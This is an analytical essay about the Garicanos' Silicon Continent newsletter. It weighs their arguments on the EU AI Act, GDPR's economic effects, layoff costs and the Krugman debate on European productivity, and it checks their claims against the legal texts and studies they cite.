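# Silicon Continent, the Garicanos' Substack on European technology and AI regulation

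## Who writes Silicon Continent and who reads it

Silicon Continent is a Substack newsletter about the European economy, especially why the European Union has fallen behind in technology. Its authors are Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics (LSE) who sat in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2022, and Pieter Garicano, managing editor of the magazine *Works in Progress*. On the About page, they say they want to understand why Europe trails the United States and Asia, first in AI but also in innovation and overall economic growth. They also promise solutions, which they expect to be much harder, and plan to use data, mostly from economics, and case studies of success or failure.

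An early post on research spending shows how the two kinds of material fit together. It compares the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission launched in 2013 to simulate a human brain and which failed to do so, with DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. European governments spend about 0.74% of GDP on research, slightly more than the 0.69% in the United States, while European businesses spend 1.3% against 2.4%. The post cites an estimate by the economist Clemens Fuest and colleagues that the mix of industries accounts for about 60% of the business gap, because the United States has more of the technology firms that spend heavily on research. Europe's shortfall is therefore in private spending. The figures support that conclusion almost on their own. The two cases make it vivid, but a critic could easily find a failed private venture and a successful public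 one and use them to argue the opposite.

Luis Garicano came to the subject from the study of firms. His research examines how organisations divide up knowledge and talent, and how this affects productivity. In his best-known models, front-line workers handle common problems and pass rare ones to specialists. He spent a decade at the University of Chicago's business school and another at the LSE before entering politics with Ciudadanos, a centrist Spanish party. According to his personal page, he was a vice-president of the centrist group Renew Europe in the European Parliament and coordinated its work on the Economic and Monetary Affairs Committee. He was also a "shadow rapporteur", the member who follows a bill on behalf of a political group, for the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Several of the Substack's arguments rest on this experience of how the EU makes law, but he worked on banking,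 the euro and public finance, and left in 2022, about two years before the EU adopted the AI Act.

The conversations that led to the blog took place when Pieter Garicano lived in Washington and Luis in London. On a Works in Progress podcast about Europe's stagnation, Pieter described himself as a European who had moved to America a few years earlier. Madrid21's *The Compliance Doom Loop* (2024), a post on a small Spanish blog, calls him Luis's son, but the two do not mention any relationship on Silicon Continent's About page.

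The Garicanos do disclose Pieter's employer and a grant. Pieter works for the magazine *Works in Progress*, which is part of the payments company Stripe, and he has promised not to write about payments or other matters related to Stripe's business. The promise does not cover Luis, who published a post in May 2025 on the digital euro, the electronic cash that the European Central Bank (ECB) is preparing, which is at least partly a payments topic. The grant came from Emergent Ventures, a programme that the economist Tyler Cowen runs at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. In *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act*, Pieter announced that the grant would let him work full time on the Substack for a few months. The Garicanos do not give the amount. Neither disclosure is evidence that anyone steered a post, but both the magazine and the grant programme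 belong to a circle that is generally friendly to technology firms and wary of regulation. That is one more reason to check the Garicanos' claims against the laws and studies they cite.

The Substack probably launched between 9 September and 12 October 2024. Luis's personal page gives the year. The About page opens with a quotation from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, dated 9 September, and Madrid21 described the early posts as a series on that report. On 12 October, Morcov (2024), in *Regulations such as the GDPR and the AI Act hinder innovation*, reproduced long extracts from a Silicon Continent post on GDPR, the EU privacy law. They included an anecdote about a small Spanish company whose database of 300,000 business contacts shrank to 15,000 on the day GDPR took effect. Morcov attributed the extracts to "a recent paper" rather than a blog post.

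Silicon Continent soon expanded well beyond digital law. Between mid-April and early July 2025 it published twelve posts, ten of them written or co-written by Luis. Only two were mainly about AI. Others covered barriers to trade inside the single market, the EU's unfinished banking union, its fragmented capital markets, the Spanish blackout and EU energy policy, and the sanctions on Russia. Posts from other periods discuss university pay, compliance officers, and whether AI will eliminate entry-level office jobs. Guests often co-write posts. Luis and his co-authors on a book about the euro, John Cochrane of Stanford and Klaus Masuch, formerly of the ECB, wrote about whether the currency could become a safe haven. Jesús Saa-Requejo co-wrote *The smart second mover*, a proposed AI strategy for Europe, and Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, wrote with Antonin Bergeaud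 and Luis about how to measure European productivity.

Silicon Continent's About page gives no subscriber count, and Reletter, a newsletter directory, shows its figure only to paying customers. Reletter lists 74 issues by June 2026, all of them free, or a little under one a week since the start. Likes are a rough measure of response, since many people may read the e-mail without leaving one. Of twelve posts from the spring of 2025, a typical one drew about 30 likes, and the most popular, on the myth of the single market, drew 101. A year later, the five most recent posts in the directory drew between 47 and 596. The most popular was *European stagnation is real*, a reply of May 2026 to the economist Paul Krugman, which also had 246 of what appear to be comments. The next had 152 likes and 12 comments. The response has clearly grown, but the peak came from a single dispute with a very famous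 opponent. The newsletter was still active on 14 June 2026, when Garicano and Grimm (2026), in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, argued against protectionism and industrial policy as answers to Europe's dependence on American AI.

There is better evidence about who some of the readers are. One is Krugman, whose *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline* counted Luis among the "smart observers" who had joined the discussion. Marginal Revolution's *Why are no trillion dollar companies being created in Europe?* recommended the new Substack in December 2024, which must have brought readers, though Cowen, who co-writes that blog, also runs the programme that funded Pieter. Luis has since been a guest on podcasts from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, which recorded its interview in December 2025. Commenters on the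 posts include at least one software engineer running a one-person AI business, who found the account of the AI Act "dreadful" news. Another commenter on the same post thought it quite reasonable to demand safety testing of an AI tutor before children use it. All this suggests an audience of economists, bloggers and people who work in technology, a good part of it American. There is little evidence here of whether officials in Brussels read the newsletter.

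### The Draghi report, GDPR and the AI Act

Three documents come up so often in the posts that the arguments make little sense without them.

The Draghi report has no legal force. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, requested it from Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the ECB (Palmowski, *The Draghi report is a big opportunity for European universities*, 2024). Draghi concluded that the technology sector largely explains the productivity gap between the EU and the United States. In his account, Europe missed most of the gains from the internet and is weak in the technologies that will matter next; only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European. He also counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. His remedies include reforming those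 laws and an extra €800 billion a year for green, digital and defence investment, according to the IMF's *Europe's Innovators Are Waking Up* (2025).

The Garicanos accept Draghi's diagnosis but support only some of his remedies. They welcome his call for a European version of DARPA, the American defence research agency. They expect little from his "EU Chairs", posts meant to attract star academics, because they think governments would share them out by country. geekway's *European Competitiveness, and How Not to Fix It* also agrees with Draghi that Europe's position in advanced technology is declining but objects to his remedies.

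GDPR, the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since May 2018 to organisations anywhere in the world that handle the personal data of people in the EU. A firm needs a legal ground for each use of such data. Consent is one of six grounds, and another is that the firm needs the data to carry out a contract with the person. The early GDPR post on Silicon Continent describes the rule too narrowly, as a duty to obtain clear consent. The other principles that matter most for AI are "purpose limitation", which allows a firm to use data only for purposes compatible with the one for which it collected them, and "data minimisation", which allows it to hold no more than that purpose requires. But AI developers often want to gather a large and varied store of data and find uses for it later. People can also demand to see, correct or delete the data a firm holds about them, and can object to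 certain decisions made solely by a machine. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Luis Garicano writes that he liked these rules as a consumer but has doubts about what they cost European firms. He says the law also appealed to members of the European Parliament because they enjoy setting rules for the whole world, and he adds a "mea culpa" for having been one of them. Companies around the world adopt EU rules everywhere because the European market is too large to leave and separate rules for each market are a nuisance, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect".

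*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains to American lawyers that the Act, which entered into force in August 2024, follows the pattern of European product-safety law. Much as with a lift or a toy, the maker has to show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. How much the maker has to show depends on the risk of the use. The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and, with medical and safety exceptions, software that infers employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. A system is high-risk because of its field, such as education, hiring or law enforcement, or because it is part of a product that the EU already regulates, such as a medical device. Its provider must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, keep logs and make human oversight possible.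 The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. An outside body is involved in this check for some systems, but for many the provider may do it alone.

For limited-risk uses, the main duty is to be open with people, for example by telling them that they are talking to a chatbot. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces almost no new obligations.

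General-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, fit this scheme badly because each has so many uses, so lawmakers gave them a separate part of the Act. Every provider of such a model must publish a summary of its training data, and the heavier duties depend on what the model can do. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models below that line. Providers of systemic-risk models must also run safety evaluations, report serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises all general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

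Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The limit is the higher of the two figures, or the lower one for small firms. Under the original timetable, the prohibitions applied from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and most of those for high-risk systems from August 2026. Pieter Garicano called for scrapping the whole law before any of these dates, in a piece that Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* later described as one of the blog's first.

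## The case against the AI Act, from its text and from inside Brussels

Garicano built his call for repeal around an imaginary start-up that has made an AI tutor and wants to sell it in the EU. In *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act*, he lists fourteen things the founders must do before release. They must meet the core duties of any provider of high-risk AI, from risk management to human oversight. They must also make the tutor's output interpretable to schools, provide cybersecurity, and set up a quality management system that includes monitoring the tutor after its sale. They must keep records for ten years, appoint a representative inside the EU, get a certificate from a designated authority, and send a regulator an assessment of the tutor's impact on fundamental rights. Finally, they must make a formal declaration of conformity and enter the tutor in an EU database. A mistake can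 bring a fine of €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher.

Garicano points out that three general-purpose models, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1, had already passed the 10^25-operation threshold for "systemic risk", though companies had safely released them months earlier. He also counts more than 55 bodies that will enforce the law. The figure seems to come from adding the AI Office to two authorities in each of the 27 member states. A market surveillance authority investigates and fines companies, and a notifying authority supervises the organisations that issue certificates. All of these bodies need staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and Garicano doubts that Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, a small German state, will find any.

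He argues that the Act puts its heaviest burdens on the uses of AI with the largest gains, such as agents that work unsupervised, and leaves alone the software that filters spam or tidies up prose. He also argues that the Act favours companies like Meta and Microsoft over start-ups, because compliance is a large fixed cost.

### Checking the example against the Regulation

An AI tutor that tests pupils and chooses their next lesson counts as high-risk, because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk fields, includes software that evaluates learning and steers it. A tutor that only explains fractions on request probably would not count. Providers can also claim an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, if they document their reasons and register the system. It was hard to know which systems were high-risk when Garicano wrote, and the *Draft Guidelines on the classification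 of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) appeared only in May 2026.

He is wrong about the certificate. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, part of an online edition of the Act, providers in every Annex III field except biometrics use "internal control", which means they check their own systems without an outside body. The start-up still has to do the assessment and is responsible for any errors in it, but it does not have to wait for a certifier or pay one. The Commission can require outside checks in education later, but it had not done so by July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, still recorded biometrics as the only Annex III field that involves certifiers.

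The fundamental rights assessment is mostly the responsibility of the school that uses the tutor, not the start-up. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires one from certain "deployers", the organisations that use a system: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of some credit and insurance systems. A private school probably has to do one too, since the European Commission's *Recital 96* counts education among the public services that private firms may provide. The start-up would have to do one only if it also ran the school, though its customers will certainly ask it for the information they need, and they are allowed to reuse an assessment it has already made.

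A European start-up also does not need a representative in the EU. Article 22 of the AI Act requires one only from providers established outside the Union, so this duty falls on the American competitor.

Another of Garicano's examples is an AI bank teller that "must be supervised not by one but by two humans". The actual rule is much narrower. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the check by two people applies to remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out individuals from a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Statewatch's *Annex I*, a civil-liberties group's reprint of the high-risk list, excludes from remote identification any system whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A teller that compares a customer's face with the photograph on file is doing exactly that, so the face check does not trigger a requirement for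 human supervision. If the bank scanned everyone who walked in and acted on the matches, two people would have to confirm each match, but they would not have to supervise the teller's other work. According to Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lawmakers wanted the check because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person, and one of the two people may be the system's operator.

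The stated fine is also wrong for a start-up. Article 99(6) applies the lower of the two caps to small firms, so a company with €1 million in revenue risks at most €30,000 per fine for breaching these duties.

That leaves eleven of the fourteen duties as Garicano lists them, and a twelfth, the conformity assessment, in a milder form. This is still a lot of work for a five-person company. His count of 55 enforcers overstates how many the start-up would face, since 27 of them supervise certifiers it will never deal with. But he was right to worry about staffing. When the European Parliament and Council amended the Act, they cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

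A later Silicon Continent post describes a real entrepreneur, an American building an adaptive tutor, who told the author in Palo Alto that he would stay out of Europe because his product would soon be illegal there. It would not be illegal, although the Act does ban one feature he might want, software that infers pupils' emotions and responds to their frustration. The tutor could probably still detect from a run of wrong answers that a pupil is stuck. The Garicanos add that GDPR would require human review at each step, which seems too strong. The right they cite covers automated decisions that significantly affect a person. It is hard to see how choosing the next exercise could qualify, though assigning a pupil to a lower school track well might.

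If founders make the entrepreneur's mistake and stay away because they think the law is stricter than it is, European pupils still lose the product. Garicano also heard of a government department that built a chatbot to search its own archives and dropped it on legal advice. He does not name the department or the rule. Stories like these suggest that the complexity of EU law deters people from much that the text allows, but blog posts that overstate the law's restrictions presumably deter them too.

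### How far the general charges hold

The Act lists the fields and products in which AI counts as high-risk. Garicano's first charge depends instead on a rule of thumb that any AI able to make a decision affecting someone in the world will be high-risk. An agent that writes software, handles customer complaints or keeps a company's accounts will usually fall outside the list, and such agents are close to the "drop-in remote workers" from which he expects the largest gains. The charge is much stronger for schools, hiring and medicine, where the high-risk duties do apply and the gains could also be large.

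He also objects to treating a general-purpose technology as a product, and asks what would have happened to the dishwasher if 19th-century governments had classed home appliances as high-risk uses of electricity. Kaminski and Selbst's comparison of the AI Act with product-safety law suggests an answer for the Act's defenders. Dishwashers are regulated products in the EU today, and their makers generally declare conformity themselves, much as the tutor's maker would. The analogy does support a complaint about timing. Engineers knew a good deal about how appliances hurt people before anyone wrote detailed standards for them, whereas the EU passed the Act first and the standards for it are still late.

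The charge about fixed costs is plausible, but the Garicanos would have a stronger case if they had estimated what the AI Act's duties cost. Garicano compares compliance to a $1 million machine that every bakery has to buy, a line he took from an earlier post on GDPR. Economists have had time to measure GDPR's effects, but the AI Act's high-risk rules have yet to apply to anyone. According to the later post, American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three. The Act cannot explain much of that gap, because its rules for such models applied only from August 2025.

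Neither post says much about the harm an untested tutor might do to a child. The reader who replied to Garicano that safety testing and some documentation were in order had the stronger argument. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that education is included because such systems can determine the course of a person's schooling and career, and badly designed ones can perpetuate discrimination. A tutor that wrongly concludes that a girl is weak at mathematics, and gives her easier problems for three years, does damage that she and her parents may never detect. Market competition might not catch it either. This doesn't show that eleven separate duties are the right remedy, and a law that required only testing and logs might achieve most of the benefit. But the Garicanos ask for repeal without saying what, if anything, should replace the Act for the tutor.

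### Gabriele Mazzini's account and the incentive to legislate

By September 2025 the Garicanos had moved from criticizing the law to asking why nobody had repealed it. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* relies heavily on Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter inside the Commission, who had just given an interview to the Zurich newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*.

The Commission published its first draft in April 2021. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Council of Ministers, where national governments negotiate, was a week from finalising its own version. As Silicon Continent retells the interview, Mazzini describes "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and von der Leyen warned of human extinction in her 2023 State of the Union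 speech. Lawmakers could have started a separate, slower process for general-purpose models, but they added a new section to the nearly finished law without rethinking its risk categories, because the terms of Parliament and the Commission were about to end and everyone wanted to show voters a result. Mazzini now wants to "stop it and undo what already applies", or at least change it substantially, and doubts whether governments should regulate AI technology at all.

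Mazzini is a good witness to the sequence of events and the mood at the time, and the dates are easy to check. His judgement is harder to weigh. Others added the section he blames most on the rush to his draft, so he has some interest in the story, but he is also disowning years of his own work, which people rarely do for advantage. He cannot tell us what a slower process would have produced. About a year and a half passed between ChatGPT's release and the final text, which is fast for Brussels but longer than a few weeks of panic. One reader of the post thought that more than ChatGPT had shaped the rules for general-purpose models, but didn't say what.

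The Garicanos themselves point out that the high-risk categories, including education, and the many layers of authorities date from before ChatGPT, so the rush does not explain why the tutor counts as high-risk. They attribute these parts of the Act to incentives instead.

The EU has a budget of about 1% of its national income and cannot levy direct taxes. An ambitious official who runs a Commission department with little money and weak powers, such as housing, therefore has one good way to earn promotion, which is to get a law passed. The official controls the first step because only the Commission can propose EU laws. Members of Parliament will help because legislating is their job. National governments in the Council will agree because they want to be seen doing something without fighting entrenched interests at home. If the law turns out to be a mistake, the people who would have to admit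 it are those who negotiated its every detail.

Luis Garicano has watched this from the inside, and the first half of the argument is convincing. The second half is weaker because of the Council. Another reader on Silicon Continent asked why governments would approve rules that hurt their own companies when a blocking minority is fairly easy to form. Four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population are enough. The post does not address this. The argument could also explain why the EU makes many laws, but not why the AI Act is a heavy one, since an official seeking promotion could as easily have proposed a light one. Garicano's impression as an insider is a reason to test the argument, but a proper test would have to compare departments with and without money, or the careers of officials who did and did not pass laws.

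The Garicanos' complaint about fragmentation is easier to assess. *The myth of the single market*, a popular post from spring 2025, makes the general claim that harmonisation can itself fragment the European market. The AI Act looks like an example, since it has one text and at least 27 national enforcers. A reader counted 15 AI regulators in Ireland alone. A lawyer friend of the author suggested that some countries might keep an AI-friendly culture by making their authorities ineffective, which would help start-ups there but leave the single market fragmented. In official texts, the European Parliament and Council also warn that member states may interpret the rules differently and apply them unevenly. Still, the Act should be compared with what governments would have done without it. Some would have written their own AI laws, and a company selling in ten countries might then have faced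 several different texts as well as different enforcers. No one has yet enforced the high-risk rules, so it is too early to know whether the Act has made fragmentation worse.

### From Draghi's pause to the Digital Omnibus

In a speech on 16 September 2025, which Silicon Continent quotes, Draghi partly sided with the critics. He called for suspending the AI Act's high-risk phase "until we better understand its drawbacks" and for judging models by their demonstrated risks. The Garicanos expected little to come of it. They wrote that Brussels had no mechanism to encourage self-correction, and they saw no urgency about the Act in the coming Digital Omnibus.

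They were too pessimistic about that. The Commission proposed amendments within about two months, Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. It moved the date for Annex III systems, including the tutor, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council conceded that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", but they blamed late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, and did not fault the law's design.

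Draghi had asked for an open-ended suspension but got a delay with fixed dates. Products already on the market get more relief. If the start-up launches its tutor before December 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply until it significantly changes the design. This rule is generous for a machine that stays the same for years, but less useful for software that its makers constantly improve. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

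Several amendments address the criticism about small firms. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, an option that only the very smallest had before, as long as they have no partner or linked companies. "Small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the small-business category, get simpler documentation and the lower cap on most fines. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI in a product is not high-risk merely because it adds convenience or improves performance. They also moved machinery from the Act's main regime to the sectoral law for machinery.

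The change to enforcement is less helpful to the start-up. The AI Office now has sole charge of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. A large AI company that builds a tutor on its own model will therefore deal with one regulator in Brussels, while a start-up that builds the same tutor on someone else's model will still deal with national authorities. The change was meant to make supervision more coherent, and it may, but it also gives large firms the kind of advantage Garicano complained about.

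The legislators also added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers general tools that lack reasonable safeguards against making such material. The aim is hard to object to, but the addition fits the Garicanos' view that bills rarely pass through Brussels without gaining new rules. Their prediction that the institutions would not correct themselves was only half right.

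*AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament's press release on the vote, presented the changes as help for companies that left the law's main provisions and risk-based approach in place. In the legal blog post *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), another critic of the high-risk rules, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that Brussels had only bought time. That slightly understates the relief for smaller firms, but it is right about the core of the law. The Omnibus did not change the 10^25 threshold or take education off the high-risk list, whereas Garicano had asked the EU to start from scratch. Founders who launch an AI tutor in 2028 will still have to meet nearly all the requirements he listed correctly in 2024, with simpler paperwork.

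## Data on privacy law, layoffs and productivity

The Garicanos base their statistical case against EU digital law on GDPR. In an early Silicon Continent post, Luis Garicano drew on work by several groups of economists to argue that the privacy law was doing European technology companies more harm than good.

### What changed after GDPR

The clearest result is a fall in venture capital deals after the law took effect in May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States and by 34.2% relative to the rest of the world. They used two databases of deals, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, and looked at roughly the first year of enforcement, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, a press release from the journal's publisher,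 INFORMS.

This kind of comparison controls for anything that hit investors everywhere at once, but not for something that happened only in America, such as an unusually good year for American start-ups. GDPR is still the likelier cause, because the effects were much smaller after the EU passed the law in April 2016 but before firms had to comply with it. The fall was also steepest among new, data-related and consumer ventures, which a privacy law should hit hardest. Even so, 26.1% may overstate Europe's loss. If a fund drops a start-up in Berlin and backs one in Boston, European investment falls and American investment rises, so the same deal counts twice in the comparison.

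Luis writes that consumer ventures suffered more than those selling to businesses, but he puts the consumer fall at up to 17.6%, well below the figure for all ventures. A total can't normally fall by more than each of its parts, so the two figures probably come from different calculations.

Later work by some of the same economists supports the main finding. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that American investors did fewer deals in the EU after the rollout and put in less money. They more often joined syndicates led by Europeans, which made up for part of the decline. In a revised version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) add that Americans less often led syndicates or invested alone.

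The effect is still small compared with the gap it might help explain. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. If GDPR cut the money invested by the full 26.1%, reversing that cut would raise the European figure to about 0.27%.

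Luis also reports that Demirer and colleagues found that two years after GDPR, EU firms stored 26% less data than American firms and had reduced their computing by 15% relative to American firms. Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Luis mentions no comparison group for the apps, and without one, the law's effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed in the store in 2018. He also notes that apps launched after GDPR had about a quarter more users on average. With half as many new apps, their total use would still have fallen by a little over a third.

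Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers, for advertising and similar services, by 15%. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. The effect faded over time, except in the category that regulators cared about most.

As Luis presents them, these studies do not put a value on privacy. A firm that stores less personal data may lose something useful, but the people in its database may gain, which was the purpose of the law. Luis mentions that apps became somewhat less intrusive, and he concedes that the evidence of failure concerns firms, "if not consumers". The studies are good evidence that GDPR was costly for business and hurt small firms more than Google, but they cannot show whether Europeans as a whole are worse off. Luis's claim that the law has hindered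 European AI is less well supported. He relies on a legal article from 2017, an estimate that GDPR made data storage 20% more expensive, and the judgement of the Draghi report, and he gives no figures for AI firms or models.

Luis proposes five changes:

- stop trying to regulate the world, and align GDPR with other laws such as California's;
- loosen the rules on data minimisation and purpose limitation;
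- move enforcement to Brussels;
- let start-ups and researchers experiment under lighter rules;
- review the economic effects of GDPR and other technology laws regularly.

The evidence best fits the case for lighter rules for small firms. None of the results he cites compares GDPR with California's law, or central with national enforcement.

### The cost of closing a failed project

In *Failure Costs*, a Silicon Continent post on labour law, Pieter Garicano took up an argument by two French entrepreneurs, Yann Coatanlem and Olivier Coste, that European companies avoid risky technology because laying people off after a failure costs so much. Coste estimates that a large restructuring costs a company two to four months' pay per worker in the United States, about 24 months' in France and 30 in Germany.

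In Pieter's example, two large companies consider the same $15 million project, which has a one-in-five chance of earning $100 million. If it fails, restructuring costs $1 million in California and $10 million in Germany. The Californian company can expect a profit of $4.2 million (20 − 15 − 0.8) and the German one a loss of $3 million (20 − 15 − 8). With a four-in-five chance of success, the difference in restructuring costs would hardly matter, since the expected profits would be $64.8 million and $63 million. A German manager therefore has a financial reason to turn down the risky project and approve the safe one. This could explain why Europe still has leading companies in cars and aircraft but few in software.

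Start-ups have few people to dismiss, but Coatanlem and Coste (2024), in *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation*, argue that high layoff costs hurt them too. Large companies buy many of the successful ones, and a buyer that may later have to lay off the staff will offer less. They calculate that this takes four percentage points off the annual return of European venture funds. From 1998 to 2022, the median fund returned 4.38% a year in Europe and 9.43% in the United States, a gap of about five points. A venture capitalist who commented on Pieter's post doubted that layoff costs are a major worry for investors, because funds depend on a few big wins and can lose only what they put in. That does not quite answer the argument that layoff costs lower sale prices. But the gap in returns could also arise if European start-ups did worse for some other reason.

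In *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, Coatanlem and Coste (2025) wrote that their case had until then rested on business experience and anecdotal evidence. For this paper, they examined about 250 restructuring plans by listed companies and divided the reported cost per layoff by the company's average pay. The chipmaker Infineon, for example, reported €140 million for 500 layoffs in Germany, or €280,000 each, which is about 50 months of its average salary. The weighted averages were 31 months of pay per layoff in Germany, 38 in France, 7 in the United States and 3.3 in Denmark.

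On these figures, German layoffs cost about four and a half times as much as American ones, not ten times. In Pieter's example, failure would then cost the German company $4.4 million, so it could expect a profit of about $1.5 million and should go ahead. If one compares Germany only with American technology firms, where layoffs cost three to five months' pay, the company again expects a loss, although at five months the project roughly breaks even.

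Company accounts are a poor source for these estimates, as Coatanlem and Coste acknowledge. The accounts rarely show what the dismissed workers earned, so the calculation assumes average pay even where older and better-paid staff left. The German average rests on 18 plans and the French on 15. The Danish average includes companies such as Novo Nordisk that reported no restructuring cost. The Italian result, 52 months, was about twice what Coatanlem and Coste knew from their own careers. Even so, the errors would have to be huge to account for the gap between 7 months and more than 30. In an academic model by Bartelsman, Gautier and De Wind, which uses economy-wide data, failure also costs about five times as much in countries with strict labour laws as in countries with loose ones.

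The evidence linking layoff costs to innovation is weaker. Coatanlem and Coste find that countries with cheaper layoffs spend far more on technology and biotech research as a share of GDP, and they suggest that cutting the cost of failure could be enough to close Europe's innovation gap. About ten countries are too few to support that conclusion. They also assign research spending mostly to a company's home country, even when it does the work elsewhere, and one large drug company can dominate the figure for a country the size of Denmark.

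In their 2024 brief, Coatanlem and Coste support the Garicanos' concern about the cost of layoffs but play down regulation and market fragmentation as causes of Europe's lag. They point to Israel, Taiwan and South Korea, whose technology firms sell to the world without a large home market. If they are right, much of what Silicon Continent publishes about digital law and the single market matters less than the cost of layoffs.

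### Whether Europe fell behind at all

In May 2026 Krugman challenged an assumption behind all these arguments, that Europe has been falling further behind. The dispute is about how to value output when prices change. Suppose America makes only software and Europe makes only cars. Europe produces $1,000 worth of cars in both 2000 and 2024, at the same price, while American software output doubles and its price halves.

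| American software | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Output and price | 100 units at $10 | 200 units at $5 |
| Value at current prices | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Value at constant 2000 prices | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Value at constant 2024 prices | $500 | $1,000 |

At current prices (those of each year), Europe's output equals America's in both 2000 and 2024. At constant 2000 prices, Europe's output falls from equal to America's to half of it. At constant 2024 prices, Europe's output starts at twice America's, and America catches up by 2024.

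Krugman prefers current prices converted at purchasing power parity, an exchange rate that adjusts for price differences between countries. On that measure, an hour of work in the euro area produced about 86% as much value as an American hour in 2000 and about 87% in 2024. At constant prices, euro area productivity starts well above the American level and ends far below it. In *Europe Versus America: A Wonkish Data Follow-up*, Krugman found the same contrast in World Bank and OECD data, but noted that the International Monetary Fund's estimates look somewhat different.

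Krugman explains the contrast in *Modeling the US-Europe Paradox (Very Wonkish)* with a model of two countries of equal size and two goods, tech and everything else. Both goods trade freely, and people everywhere spend a share τ of their income on tech. Workers in both countries are equally productive in everything else, and that productivity never changes. Only America makes tech, where productivity grows at a rate ρ. Tech is then 2τ of American GDP, so measured growth is 2τρ in America and zero in Europe, while real wages rise by τρ in both. If τ is 5% and ρ is 10%, American GDP grows by 1% a year and European GDP doesn't grow, but real wages rise by 0.5% a year in both places.

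Wages stay equal because America still makes some of the other good, since Krugman assumes that τ is less than half. That good has one world price, so the Americans who make it earn the same wage as Europeans, and tech firms can hire them at that wage. Competition then passes the gains from tech to buyers everywhere through lower prices. As real-world evidence, Krugman cites a finding by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago that information technology makes up 8% of American output but accounts for almost half of productivity growth since the late 1980s.

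Pieter and Luis replied on Silicon Continent that households mostly buy things nobody can import, such as housing, childcare and haircuts. They argued that when American tech firms hire people away from hairdressing, hairdressers' wages rise in America but not in Germany. This objection is weaker than it looks because, in Krugman's model, the freely traded good holds down all American wages, including hairdressers', as long as America still makes it. Adding haircuts to the model does not change that unless something else lets tech firms pay more.

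The Garicanos' point about profits could supply what is missing. They put Apple's margins at around 40%, far above what the model allows, and six American technology companies are worth $21 trillion, more than all of Europe's stock markets. Americans hold most American shares, so European customers miss part of the gain. DeLong (2026), another economist, sided with Krugman and argued that the benefits go mainly to users everywhere. Krugman replied that wages and profits together make up GDP, so a growing American advantage should appear in GDP at current prices, and it does not. That is a good answer, but it overlooks that rising share prices make shareholders richer without counting as GDP, and that American companies book large profits in Ireland, which inflates output in the euro area.

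The Garicanos cite OECD income figures for 2021, adjusted for household size and purchasing power. The median American had about 30% more disposable income than the median Dutch person, 31% more than the median German and 52% more than the median French person. These figures undermine the idea that only the rich do better in America. But they cover only one year, so they cannot show that a gap grew. They also subtract the taxes that pay for European healthcare without adding the value of the care.

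The Garicanos' best point about the trend concerns hours worked. Americans work more than Europeans, but Birinci, Karabarbounis and See found in a 2026 paper that about half of the 1990s gap had closed by the end of the 2010s. Longer American hours therefore can't explain why American output grew faster.

### The second round

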